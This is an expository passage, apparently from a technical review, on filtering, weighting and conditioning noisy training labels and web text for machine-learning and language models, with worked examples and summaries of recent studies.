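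Co-teaching and DivideMix are now mainly baselines for newer methods, many of which rely on image features learned without labels. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such features, from the model DINOv2, to find each image's nearest neighbours. When an image passes the small-loss test, its neighbours with the same label are accepted too. XMix uses twice as many neighbours for the class with the fewest accepted images, which partly corrects the bias against classes that are hard to learn. It also estimates the noise rate from how often neighbours' labels match, but the estimate is only accurate enough to classify the rate as low, moderate, high or extreme.

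| Random noise in CIFAR-10 | DivideMix | DivideMix with XMix's additions | Best version of XMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 80% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 91.2% | 95.9% |

Even with 90% noise, the correct label is about twice as common as any other, which helps explain the 95.9% accuracy. Random replacement sometimes picks the right label by chance, so 19% of the labels are correct and each of the nine wrong classes gets only 9%. The newer methods make little difference at 20% noise, and part of their advantage at 90% comes from the outside images used to train DINOv2.

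Comparing an image's label with its neighbours' labels can also miss errors if annotators mislabelled a whole cluster of similar images in the same way. Another feature-based method, TopoFilter, keeps only the largest connected group of examples in each class, according to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026). It could therefore discard a rare subtype that forms a small group of its own. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) describes a simpler way to use unlabelled images, which is to train the network on the images alone before showing it any noisy labels, so that it memorises fewer of those labels early on.

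### Quality filters for web text

Developers of language models filter far more aggressively, often discarding most of the text they collect from the web. They commonly use a classifier-based quality filter. They train a classifier to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages, score every page by how much it resembles the trusted set, and keep the top few per cent.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the usual explanation that the filtered text resembles the trusted text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections, using five different trusted sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter, although the strictest filter lowered it when the trusted set was mathematical web pages. But the models'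 loss on the trusted text first fell and then rose, except when the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the models worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

This happens because the classifier ranks a document by how common such documents are in the trusted set divided by how common they are on the web. Suppose explanatory articles make up 30% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while exam questions make up 5% and 0.1%. The ratios are 3 and 50, so a strict filter keeps the exam questions and drops the articles. The model then gets worse at predicting the articles, which are six times as common in the trusted set as the exam questions.

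To test this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the bottom one. The top part was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains why test scores improved. These results are good evidence that the filters select for a style that suits common tests, but weaker evidence that they select for general quality.

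They also report that filtered text can beat the trusted text itself, by 53.8% to 50.1%, but the "trusted" text in that experiment was the top 20% of web pages from an earlier round of filtering, because the original set was too small to train on. The result shows that a stricter second round helped, not that filtered text can beat a large collection of carefully written documents. In all these experiments the researchers had enough web text that even strict filters did not force them to repeat it, which is the usual drawback of strict filtering.

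### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English function words | 50.4% | 338 million |
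| Little repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured the average loss on three cleaner collections of text. For a model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with the first four filters in the table. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filters after enough training, and it did so sooner with larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with one billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

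DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage, since 14 million tokens are very few for a model of that size. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample again did better, though it was still almost seven times as large.

They then added two kinds of junk to the training data. Random strings of letters, which contain no information about language, made small models worse, but the gap shrank as models grew. The second kind was additional web documents with their words in random order, which still carry some information because words like "France" and "Paris" appear together. At 330 million parameters, adding any but the largest amount of shuffled text beat training on the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The largest amount, eight times the original sample, had not caught up by 100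 billion tokens, though the researchers expected that it would.

The benefit disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model has no context yet and so cannot tell whether the text is shuffled. Later in the document, it can recognise junk and predict it separately. A quality tag would give the model the same information from the start.

Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple linear model that can learn only r separate patterns. If good text and junk have clearly different inputs, a model with a large enough r learns the patterns in both, and the junk does no harm. A smaller model learns the patterns that reduce the loss most, whether they come from good text or junk. Suppose the good patterns would reduce the loss by 5, 3 and 1 and the junk patterns by 4 and 2. A model that can learn only three patterns learns those that reduce the loss by 5, 4 and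 3 and misses the good pattern that would reduce it by 1, while a model that can learn five learns them all.

Larger pools need more training before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. At one billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Using models of up to 7 billion parameters, the researchers extrapolated to a pool of 240 trillion tokens and put the crossover near 10³⁰ floating-point operations. They estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1/2,000 of that. The projection assumes a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested and covers only RefinedWeb, so it is a rough guide to when stricter filters would lose their advantage.

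The finding also concerns poor text rather than wrong text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if that sentence appears often enough in its training data. They argue that such content is rare in Common Crawl. For test questions in four subjects, a language model found at least ten times as many documents there that supported the correct answers as contradicted them. Annotation sets can have far higher error rates, and nothing marks a wrong label on an ordinary input as junk, so the study is little reason to keep bad labels.

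### Where filtering pays

Filtering makes the most sense when compute is limited, because training on a poor document then takes the place of training on a better one. By the projection above, compute is limited in every current training run on the whole of Common Crawl.

Filtering also helps when many labels are wrong and the filter can find them. Mohri and colleagues show that, for this to work, the filter must keep a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones among examples similar to the question at hand. If 70% of those labels are correct and the filter keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the correct share rises to 87.5%. If the correct labels are hard to learn and the filter keeps only 20% of them, but still 30% of the wrong ones, the correct share falls to 61%. A filter can therefore help overall and still do harm on some kinds of question.

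Evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) cut a set of about 2.08 million examples by 44.9%, and the average score on six tests rose from 67.78 to 68.83. The whole gain came from one reasoning test, BBH, which rose by 10.1 points, while the average of the other five fell by about 0.8 points.

Filtering can also keep a model from learning a subject, even from accurate text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier scored individual tokens, and training ignored the loss on medical tokens and, in one variant, also replaced them with a placeholder. When their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained with replacement, an unfiltered model could match its loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were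 removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject, since it could remove a medical sentence and keep the rest of the page.

Small increases in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective. Rathi and Radford could compensate by lowering the threshold for removing a token, which removes nearly all the medical text but also more harmless text. Large enough models can relearn much of the harmless material from the remaining text.

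### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Rathi and Radford's default threshold maximised the F1 score, which balances the share of flagged tokens that are medical against the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. A developer removing dangerous content should flag more, and a developer with scarce data should usually flag less. For ordinary label noise, the estimated noise rate is a reasonable starting point, with a separate threshold for each class so that hard classes don't disappear.

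The length of the training run limits how much data a filter can discard. If a developer has 2 trillion tokens, plans to train on 1 trillion counting repeats, and wants no more than four passes over the filtered data, the filter must keep at least 250 billion tokens, or 12.5%.

Within these limits, the best way to choose a threshold is to train models at several thresholds and compare them on a target set that was not used to build the filter. Small trial models take little compute to train, but they can make an overly strict filter look best, as the 15-million-parameter model did. Trials at two or three model sizes show whether the best threshold loosens as models grow.

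Each trial also needs a control in which the developer removes the same number of examples at random and trains for the same number of steps. Suppose the full set gives 70% accuracy, the filtered set 72% and the random subset 68%. Removing data at random lowered accuracy by two points, and using the scores to choose which examples to remove gave a result four points higher than that. If the random subset had also reached 72%, the improvement could not be attributed to the scores. *ZGCM-1* compares three levels of filtering without such a control, so its results can't separate the effect of quality from that of a smaller dataset.

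Several random subsets are better than one, because a one-point difference in accuracy can arise by chance. Another useful comparison is a subset with the same number of examples from each class as the filtered set. If this matches the filtered set's accuracy, the filter has only changed the mix of classes, which a developer can do without reliability scores.

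## Weighting: letting better labels count for more

A filter gives full weight to a label just above its threshold and none to a label just below it, although the two are about equally likely to be right. Weighting avoids this jump. Developers can set the weights in advance from scores, derive them from known error rates, or tune them on a small set of trusted examples.

### Exponential weights and temperature

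A common formula for turning a score into a weight is

weight = exp(score/β),

where β is a positive number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best-scoring examples.

The careful and careless raters from the first section illustrate the effect. Suppose each label's score is again the log-odds that its rater is right (2.94 or 0.41). On ordinary questions whose true answer is yes, the model then learns these probabilities of "yes":

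| Temperature | Weight of a careful label relative to a careless one | Learned probability | Effective sample size (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain training) | 1 | 0.81 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 804 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.93 | 662 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 0.95 | 605 |
| Near zero (filtering) | Unlimited | 0.95 | 600 |

The temperature therefore covers the whole range from plain training to filtering. No setting helps on the dialect questions, where every label has the same score.

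When scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the formula raises the average score of the training data by s²/β and multiplies the effective sample size by exp(−(s/β)²). If β equals s, the average rises by one standard deviation and the effective sample size falls to 37% of the original. Keeping only the top 37% of examples would raise the average by almost exactly as much. Halving β to s/2 raises the average by two standard deviations but cuts the effective sample size to less than 2% of the original.

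Hu and colleagues' exp(score/5) weights were mild by this standard. Most of their scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so the effective sample size was probably at least three quarters of the original, and the weighted data differed little from the unweighted data.

### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

The exponential form comes from reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward that followed an action. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive it as follows. Suppose a policy μ (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) produced the data. They look for the policy that earns the most reward without moving too far from μ, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution is

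π*(action | situation) ∝ μ(action | situation) · exp((R − V)/β),

where R is the reward that followed the action and V is the average reward in that situation. The temperature β sets the penalty for moving away from μ. Since the data already come from μ, training on them with weights exp((R − V)/β) teaches the model to imitate π*. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. DPO starts from the same solution.

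The older method, reward-weighted regression, weights each response by exp(R/β), without subtracting V. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt earn rewards of 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard prompt earn 4 and 2. With β = 1, the worse response to the easy prompt counts 55 times as much as the better response to the hard one. Subtracting each prompt's average reward gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 for the easy prompt and +1 and −1 for the hard one. The better response to the hard prompt then counts 4.5 times as much as the worse response to the easy one.

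Subtracting the average doesn't change the relative weights of responses to the same prompt, so a flexible enough model with unlimited data would learn the same from either method. In practice, Peng and colleagues report a final score of 5,813 for advantage weighting and 406 for reward weighting on a simulated two-legged walker. Part of the gap arose because their method also reused data from earlier rounds of training, but skipping the subtraction alone also lowered performance noticeably. The two methods tied on one task, a trotting dog. Reward weighting also did poorly in an experiment on pretraining language models, which a later section covers.

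In the experiments closest to ordinary training on labels, which used fixed datasets of a million steps, advantage weighting matched or beat the policies that had generated the data. It could do so because those policies' actions varied in quality and the recorded rewards showed which were better. With labels, this information has to come from the reliability scores.

Low temperatures can produce very large weights, so Peng and colleagues capped theirs at 20. At their temperature of 0.05, every action with an advantage above 0.15 gets the same weight of 20. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same capped formula.

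*Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) measured what happens when weights are too uneven. Its weights were ratios between two probability distributions, which the researchers softened by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. (For exponential weights, a power of 0.5 is the same as doubling the temperature.) In the longer of two training runs, the results were:

| Power | Effective sample size | Largest weight | Change in return compared with no weights |
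|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 2.5 | +4.3 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 6.9 | +6.1 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 147 | −16.3 |

The full ratio weights are correct in theory. Kimura and Hino explain that they are unbiased but unstable in small samples, and that softening them reduces the instability but introduces bias. A developer without trusted data for tuning the temperature could start with a value that keeps the effective sample size above half the actual sample size. That threshold comes from one reinforcement learning experiment, so it is only a starting point.

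Another limitation of positive weights is that, at any temperature, they never directly push the model away from a bad response. Even the worst response in the dataset is an example to imitate, only with less weight. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), which trains small language models on weighted responses from a larger one, therefore adds a separate penalty that lowers the probability of incorrect responses.

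### Correcting the loss for known error rates

In the running example, no temperature takes the learned probability above 0.95, because careful raters make mistakes too. A developer who knows the error rates can remove this bias. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) give the method for yes-or-no labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let a be the chance that a rater records a true "yes" as "no", and b the chance that a rater records a true "no" as "yes". For a recorded "yes",

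corrected loss = [(1 − b) · loss("yes") − a · loss("no")] / (1 − a − b),

where loss("yes") and loss("no") are the ordinary losses that the model would have under each label. For a recorded "no", a and b change places, and so do the two losses. The method requires a + b to be less than 1.

The careless raters flip 40% of labels in both directions, so a = b = 0.4 and the corrected loss is three times the loss on the recorded label minus twice the loss on the opposite label. On a question whose true answer is yes, 60% of labels are "yes" and 40% are "no", and the average is

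0.6 · [3 · loss("yes") − 2 · loss("no")] + 0.4 · [3 · loss("no") − 2 · loss("yes")] = loss("yes").

The terms for "no" cancel. On average, training on the noisy labels is the same as training on the true ones.

This correction is accurate on average, but it makes the estimates much less precise. If a share s of the labels on some kind of question are "yes", the corrected loss trains the model toward a probability of 5s − 2. For the dialect questions, 30 "yes" labels out of 50 give exactly 1, the true answer. Multiplying s by 5 also multiplies the standard error by 5 and the variance by 25. With 50 labels, the standard error grows from 7 percentage points to 35, and getting it back to 7 would take 1,250 labels. If 27 of the 50 labels had been "yes", the model would have learned 0.70. With 33, the formula gives 1.30, which is not a probability, and training would push the model's confidence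 up without limit.

In general, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b)², which is 1.2 when raters flip 5% of labels and 2.8 when they flip 20%. After correction, one careless label is worth about a hundredth of a careful one for estimating these probabilities. On the ordinary questions, where careful labels are plentiful, a developer loses almost nothing by throwing the careless labels away. Correction is more useful on the dialect questions, which have only careless labels.

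Results on six small datasets, with 215 to 2,086 examples each, fit this pattern. Compared with four other methods, the corrected loss had the best accuracy or tied for it on four of the six datasets when 20% of labels were flipped in both directions, but on only one when 40% were flipped. Natarajan and colleagues chose the error rates that worked best in cross-validation on the noisy data, rather than giving the method the true rates. They also found that entering wrong rates usually did little harm to accuracy. This is because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, and wrong rates mostly change its confidence.

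Correction matters more for accuracy when one kind of error is much more common than the other. Suppose raters miss 55% of abusive messages but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones. Only 45% of messages like a given abusive one are then labelled "abusive", so plain training favours "harmless". Natarajan and colleagues prove that positive weights can fix this. If a is the rate of missed abuse and b is the rate of false flags, "abusive" labels get the weight (1 + a − b)/2 and "harmless" labels get (1 − a + b)/2, which here are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted totals for the abusive message are then 0.34 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "harmless". This version has no negative terms and only one number to tune, but it corrects the model's top answer and not its probabilities.

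Another common approach corrects the prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives "yes" probability p, a careless rater should record "yes" with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), and training compares this number with the recorded label. The loss can't fall without limit, because p stays between 0 and 1. A correction of this type beat Co-teaching on handwritten digits with 20% random noise.

All these corrections assume that error rates depend only on the true class. If the careless raters were right on just 45% of dialect questions, the corrected loss would teach the model a probability of 0.25 for the true answer, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.45. (Both weighting and noise correction also have versions for DPO, which a later section describes.)

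### Learning the weights from a target set

A developer who knows neither the error rates nor a good temperature can search for weights that make the trained model do well on a target set, the small set of trusted examples. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this for reward models. The basic method has four steps:

1. Give every training example a weight of 1 and train the model.
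2. Measure the loss on the target set, and calculate how it would change if each example's weight had been slightly higher. This requires differentiating the target loss through the training run itself, and the result is known as a metagradient.
3. Lower the weights of examples that raise the target loss and raise the weights of examples that reduce it. Set any negative weight to zero.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

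In a training run of a single step, the metagradient compares the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters with the direction that would reduce loss on the target set. Examples that push in a similar direction gain weight, and examples that push the opposite way lose it. Over many steps, the metagradient also includes how an early example affects what the model learns from later ones.

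Differentiating through a whole run for every update takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues usually split the run into 10 or 20 segments and updated the weights after each one, based on that segment alone. Using single-step segments, as some earlier methods did, made the results much worse. They suggest this partly explains why earlier attempts failed to learn useful weights.

Separate weights for each example can't be applied to new data, so they also trained a formula that calculates the weight from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The embeddings of the prompt and its two responses contain 4,608 numbers in total. The formula multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that keeps the result positive. It did about as well as separate weights, using 4,609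 parameters for about 45,000 examples.

The main training set contained about 155,000 votes by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses. One target set, STEM, contained 6,796 preference pairs on science, mathematics and coding. Qualified annotators judged some of these pairs, and the rest came from checking whether mathematical solutions were correct. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a loss of 0.663 on separate STEM test pairs when the votes had equal weights, and 0.557 with learned weights. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. Learned weights raised the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct preferences from 51.5% to 57.3%.

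Much of this improvement may have nothing to do with wrong labels. With the STEM target set, examples relevant to science and coding get more weight, so a sincere vote between two poems can get a low weight. A learned weight measures how useful an example is for the target, which depends only partly on how reliable the example is.

A more direct test of reliability mixed the human votes with 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from users trying to manipulate the results. The target was a set of Arena votes on expert-level prompts. The weights of the flagged votes fell during the procedure, and in almost all the mixtures the reward model recovered the performance it had lost.

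Driss and colleagues also tested labels from a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human votes 68% of the time. With equal weights, a reward model trained on 45,000 human votes did better than one trained on 110,000 of the judge's labels, and adding the judge's labels to the human votes did not help. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. This is probably the most useful result for a developer with a small budget for human labels and an unlimited supply of cheap ones.

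### Learned weights compared with selection

In a separate comparison on the STEM target, learned weights reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of three selection methods. The selection methods also estimate each example's effect on the target loss, but they do it once, using approximations that need less compute, and then keep the top-scoring examples. Learned weights had the lowest loss on all four training sets, by margins of 0.025 to 0.041.

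That doesn't settle whether weighting is better than filtering, because the methods differed in their scores as well as in how they applied them. Turning the learned weights into a filter and training on the filtered data would separate the two effects. The learned weights also took more computation. On 77,000 votes, they needed about 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no method using less computation matched in the comparison.

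When the selection methods kept only 10% of the votes, test losses were between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. One possible cause is a shift towards pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. These made up 80.6% of the pairs that one method, TracIn, kept at this level, compared with 40.3% of the full set. (The paper's main text describes a drift towards longer responses, but the counts in its appendix show the opposite.) A reward model trained on the selected pairs could learn to favour short responses and then do badly on a test set where people often prefer long ones.

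Response length can't be the whole explanation, because the method with the highest loss kept pairs in which the shorter response won only 57% of the time. Repetition probably contributed too. The researchers repeated the remaining votes to keep the training run at its original length, so each one appeared ten times.

### Transfer and other targets

Driss and colleagues reused weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, unchanged, to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These weights worked better than equal weights at every size. The embedding formula, trained on a set with 45,000 of the votes, also helped when it assigned weights to all 155,000. A developer can therefore do the compute-intensive search once, on a small model and part of the data, instead of repeating it for every new model.

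Weights can also be chosen to improve a target that is hard to train on directly. In one experiment, the aim was to rank chatbots correctly by the average reward of their responses. Training the reward model with the ordinary loss gave a correlation of 0.54 with the true ranking, and training it with a ranking loss gave 0.33. Keeping the ordinary loss but choosing weights that improved the ranking raised the correlation to 0.63.

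Trusted examples are often scarce, so it matters how many of them the method uses up. Driss and colleagues compared adding all their STEM pairs to the training data with holding back 250 as a target set and training on the rest. Holding them back gave lower test loss at every budget they tried. A small target set can be enough because it is used only to identify which training examples help, and the model still learns the task from the training examples.

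Lowering the loss on the target set also doesn't always lower the test loss. With the expert prompts as the target, a few updates improved the test loss on some training sets, but further updates made it worse while the target loss kept falling. The researchers used another 100 examples to decide when to stop, so the method needs two trusted sets, plus a third to measure the result.

Any bias in the target set also passes into the weights. If its annotators prefer confident answers to correct ones, votes for confident answers gain weight. The expert target set is made of Arena votes, so it can't reveal a bias that Arena's users share. If a target set has no dialect questions, useful labels on such questions may lose weight without anyone noticing.

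Some methods combine selection with learned weights. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) chooses a varied group of useful examples for fine-tuning language models, then calculates their weights. A preliminary run that allowed negative weights failed because the calculation used some examples to cancel out others and training became unstable. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) estimates each example's effect on a later decision and uses that score in the exponential formula, which is simpler than searching for every weight.

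### When weights stop working

The main objection to weighting is that its effect can disappear during training. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the class weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number. Networks trained with different weights agreed on individual images about as often as networks trained with the same weights but different random starting values.

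For example, suppose a model has one input, x, and two training examples, a "yes" at x = 1 with a weight of 256 and a "no" at x = −1 with a weight of 1. The model gives "yes" log-odds of kx + c, so its answer changes from "no" to "yes" at the boundary x = −c/k. Once k is fairly large, the best value of c is half the natural logarithm of 256, or 2.77. With k = 10, the boundary is at −0.28, closer to the "no" example, as it should be given the weights.

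But the data are separable, meaning that some boundary classifies every example correctly. The model can therefore always reduce its loss by increasing k, which makes it more confident. At k = 20 the boundary lies at −0.14, and as k grows it approaches 0, exactly halfway between the examples, where equal weights would have put it from the start.

A large network can fit almost any training set by memorising its labels, including the wrong ones. Giving a wrong label a weight of 0.1 divides its loss by ten, but that loss still reaches zero only when the model predicts the wrong label with certainty. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the weights still had little effect by the end of training. Noise-corrected losses have the same weakness. One such loss is three times the loss on the recorded label minus twice the loss on the opposite label. For a single example, it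 is lowest when the model predicts the recorded label with certainty, even if that label is wrong.

Filtering doesn't have this problem, because a removed label has a weight of exactly zero and never affects the model. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class and stayed there, even with weights meant to compensate for the removal.

### Replies to the objection

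Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, confirmed the result mathematically and showed where it stops applying. They proved that, for a linear model on separable data, weights change how quickly the boundary reaches its final position but not the position itself. The remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of training steps, so weights can matter for a long time in practice. Training goes fastest when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights. Reliability weighting often gives these examples smaller weights, because raters tend to make more mistakes on hard examples.

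Weights have a permanent effect when no boundary can fit all the labels. Xu and colleagues prove that, on the part of the data a linear model can't separate, the weights determine a single final solution. In the simplest case, the labels contradict each other. If 60 raters answer "yes" to a question and 40 answer "no", no model can fit every label, and the weights determine what it learns however long training lasts. The running example works this way because the model treats similar questions as the same. If every question were unique and the network memorised each answer, the weighting figures in the table above would no longer hold. This gives developers who plan to use weights another reason to keep several raw labels per item instead of merging them.

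Anything that stops the model from becoming ever more confident, such as early stopping or L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserves the effect of the weights. In the two-example model, a penalty that held k at 10 would keep the boundary at −0.28. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Relying on regularisation, however, makes the effect of the weights depend on an unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty.

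Learned weights can also lose their effect. Xu and colleagues found that when a method adjusts the weights and the model together to reduce the same training loss, the weights drift towards a constant once the model fits the data. Driss and colleagues avoid this by choosing weights that reduce the loss on a separate target set.

Modern fine-tuning mostly resembles the early part of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, when weights still affect the model's predictions. Developers often fine-tune large models for only a few passes through the data, and the reward models in the 2026 study were trained for just one. Byrd and Lipton's test on a language model supports this comparison. They fine-tuned BERT, which usually gets three or four passes, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle.

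The objection still applies to small datasets that a developer repeats many times and to large models that memorise examples after a few passes. A developer can check for memorisation by recording the training loss separately for high-weight and low-weight labels. If the model also predicts nearly all the low-weight labels with confidence, including ones known to be wrong, it has memorised them. The remedy is to stop training earlier or remove those labels.

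## Conditioning: telling the model how good each label is

A network memorises a wrong label more slowly when the label has a low weight, but it can still memorise it. Conditioning gives the network information about the label, such as who gave it or how good it is, so the network can use that information to predict the label instead of memorising it from the input. Developers can supply this information only during training, or they can put a quality tag before each example and set the tag to a chosen value when they use the model.

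### Metadata in training only

Suppose one of several annotators labels images at random. A network that sees only the images can fit this person's labels only by memorising each one, but if it also sees who gave each label, it can learn that this person's labels have nothing to do with the image. There is no annotator when the model is in use, however, so it must also work without the annotator's identity.

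Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, proposed TRAM, a network with two output heads:

1. Shared layers turn the input into a set of features.
2. One head receives the features and the metadata and predicts the recorded label.
3. The other head receives only the features and predicts the same label.
4. Each head learns from its own errors, but only the errors of the head with metadata change the shared layers.
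5. In use, the developer keeps only the head without metadata, so predictions cost no more than an ordinary network's.

Step 4 protects the shared features from the random clicker's labels. The head without metadata can fit those labels only through the image, so its errors would otherwise train the shared layers to memorise them.

In an artificial test, Collier and colleagues gave 30% of 2,500 training points a random value, while the rest followed a sine wave. One network was trained with a flag marking the random points, and another without it. They then froze both networks' features and fitted a simple model on top of each, using the same noisy data without the flag. The features learned with the flag gave a nearly perfect fit, and the others a much worse one. In a yes-or-no version of the test, the classifier built on the features learned with the flag agreed with the best possible classifier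 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the other.

Another option is to train a single network that takes the metadata as an input. To make a prediction, the developer runs the network with many metadata values drawn from the training set, which can take about 1,000 values, and averages the results. This method usually assumes that the metadata are unrelated to the input. That is false in the running example, because careless raters gave all the dialect labels. The average would include predictions of what careful raters say about dialect questions, even though the training data contain no such labels.

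Neither method is designed to give a careful rater's answer. On the ordinary questions whose true answer is yes, averaging gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81, the same as plain training. TRAM's second head learns 0.81 too, because it trains on the same labels with equal weights. Both methods help by producing better features, so they should help most when a network would otherwise memorise many wrong labels.

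### Which metadata help

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10H, with metadata for each label, and CIFAR-10N, with only batch averages. They made the labels much worse than usual by choosing a wrong one whenever any annotator had given one. This left 35% of the labels correct in CIFAR-10H and 60% in CIFAR-10N, compared with 95% and 83% when they picked labels at random. Test accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on the metadata:

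| Metadata in training | CIFAR-10H, TRAM | CIFAR-10H, averaging | CIFAR-10N, TRAM | CIFAR-10N, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| The real metadata | 64.9 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| A flag for wrong labels | 63.3 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| The flag, plus the recorded label if it is wrong | 67.8 | 74.4 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| The recorded label for every image | 38.3 | 29.5 | 48.9 | 22.6 |

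The real metadata raised TRAM's accuracy by about ten points on CIFAR-10H, though the same network reached 88.4% with correct labels. On CIFAR-10N, the real metadata made no difference to TRAM. This is probably because they are coarse, since a flag for each label raised accuracy by more than seven points.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain these results as a learning shortcut. If the metadata make a wrong label easy to predict, the head that receives them can memorise the label without using the image, and the shared layers learn mainly from the correct labels. The fourth row allows this shortcut only for wrong labels and has the best results. A developer who knew which labels were wrong could remove them, so this row is an upper bound rather than a practical option. In the last row, the shortcut also covers the correct labels. The head with metadata soon fits every label by copying it,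 and the shared layers learn almost nothing about images.

Real metadata can accidentally reveal labels. If one doctor reviewed only confirmed pneumonia cases, that doctor's identity predicts the label "pneumonia" perfectly. Before training, a developer can check for this by trying to predict the labels from the metadata alone.

The size of the network matters for the same reason. Enlarging the head that sees the metadata improved accuracy on CIFAR-10H, but enlarging the shared layers beyond a certain point lowered it, because they could then memorise wrong labels from the images. Adding a different random vector to each image's metadata gave the head an easy way to memorise individual examples, and raised TRAM's accuracy from 64.9% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10H and from 80.5% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10N.

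Sparse over-parameterization, which uses no metadata and learns a separate correction for each label, did even better on CIFAR-10N, at 87.9%, but reached only 59.2% on CIFAR-10H. Combining it with TRAM gave 88.5% on CIFAR-10N and 70.9% on CIFAR-10H. Metadata for each label are therefore worth collecting, but a developer who has only batch averages would do better to start with a method that needs no metadata.

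Later methods for using privileged information build on the same idea. *Pi-DUAL* (2023) models wrong labels as a function of side information about the annotation process. *Knockout* (2024) trains a single network and randomly replaces all the metadata with a placeholder value half of the time, so that the network also learns to predict without metadata.

### Control tokens and quality tags

A developer can keep the metadata as an input, instead of averaging over them, and set them to a favourable value. This is easy with language models because the input can be ordinary text. CTRL, a language model from 2019, trained on documents that began with a control code for their source or subject, and users steered its writing by choosing a code. Quark (2022) used control tokens for quality. It sorted a model's outputs into bands by reward, put a token for the band before each output, trained the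 model on all of them, and then generated new text with the token for the best band.

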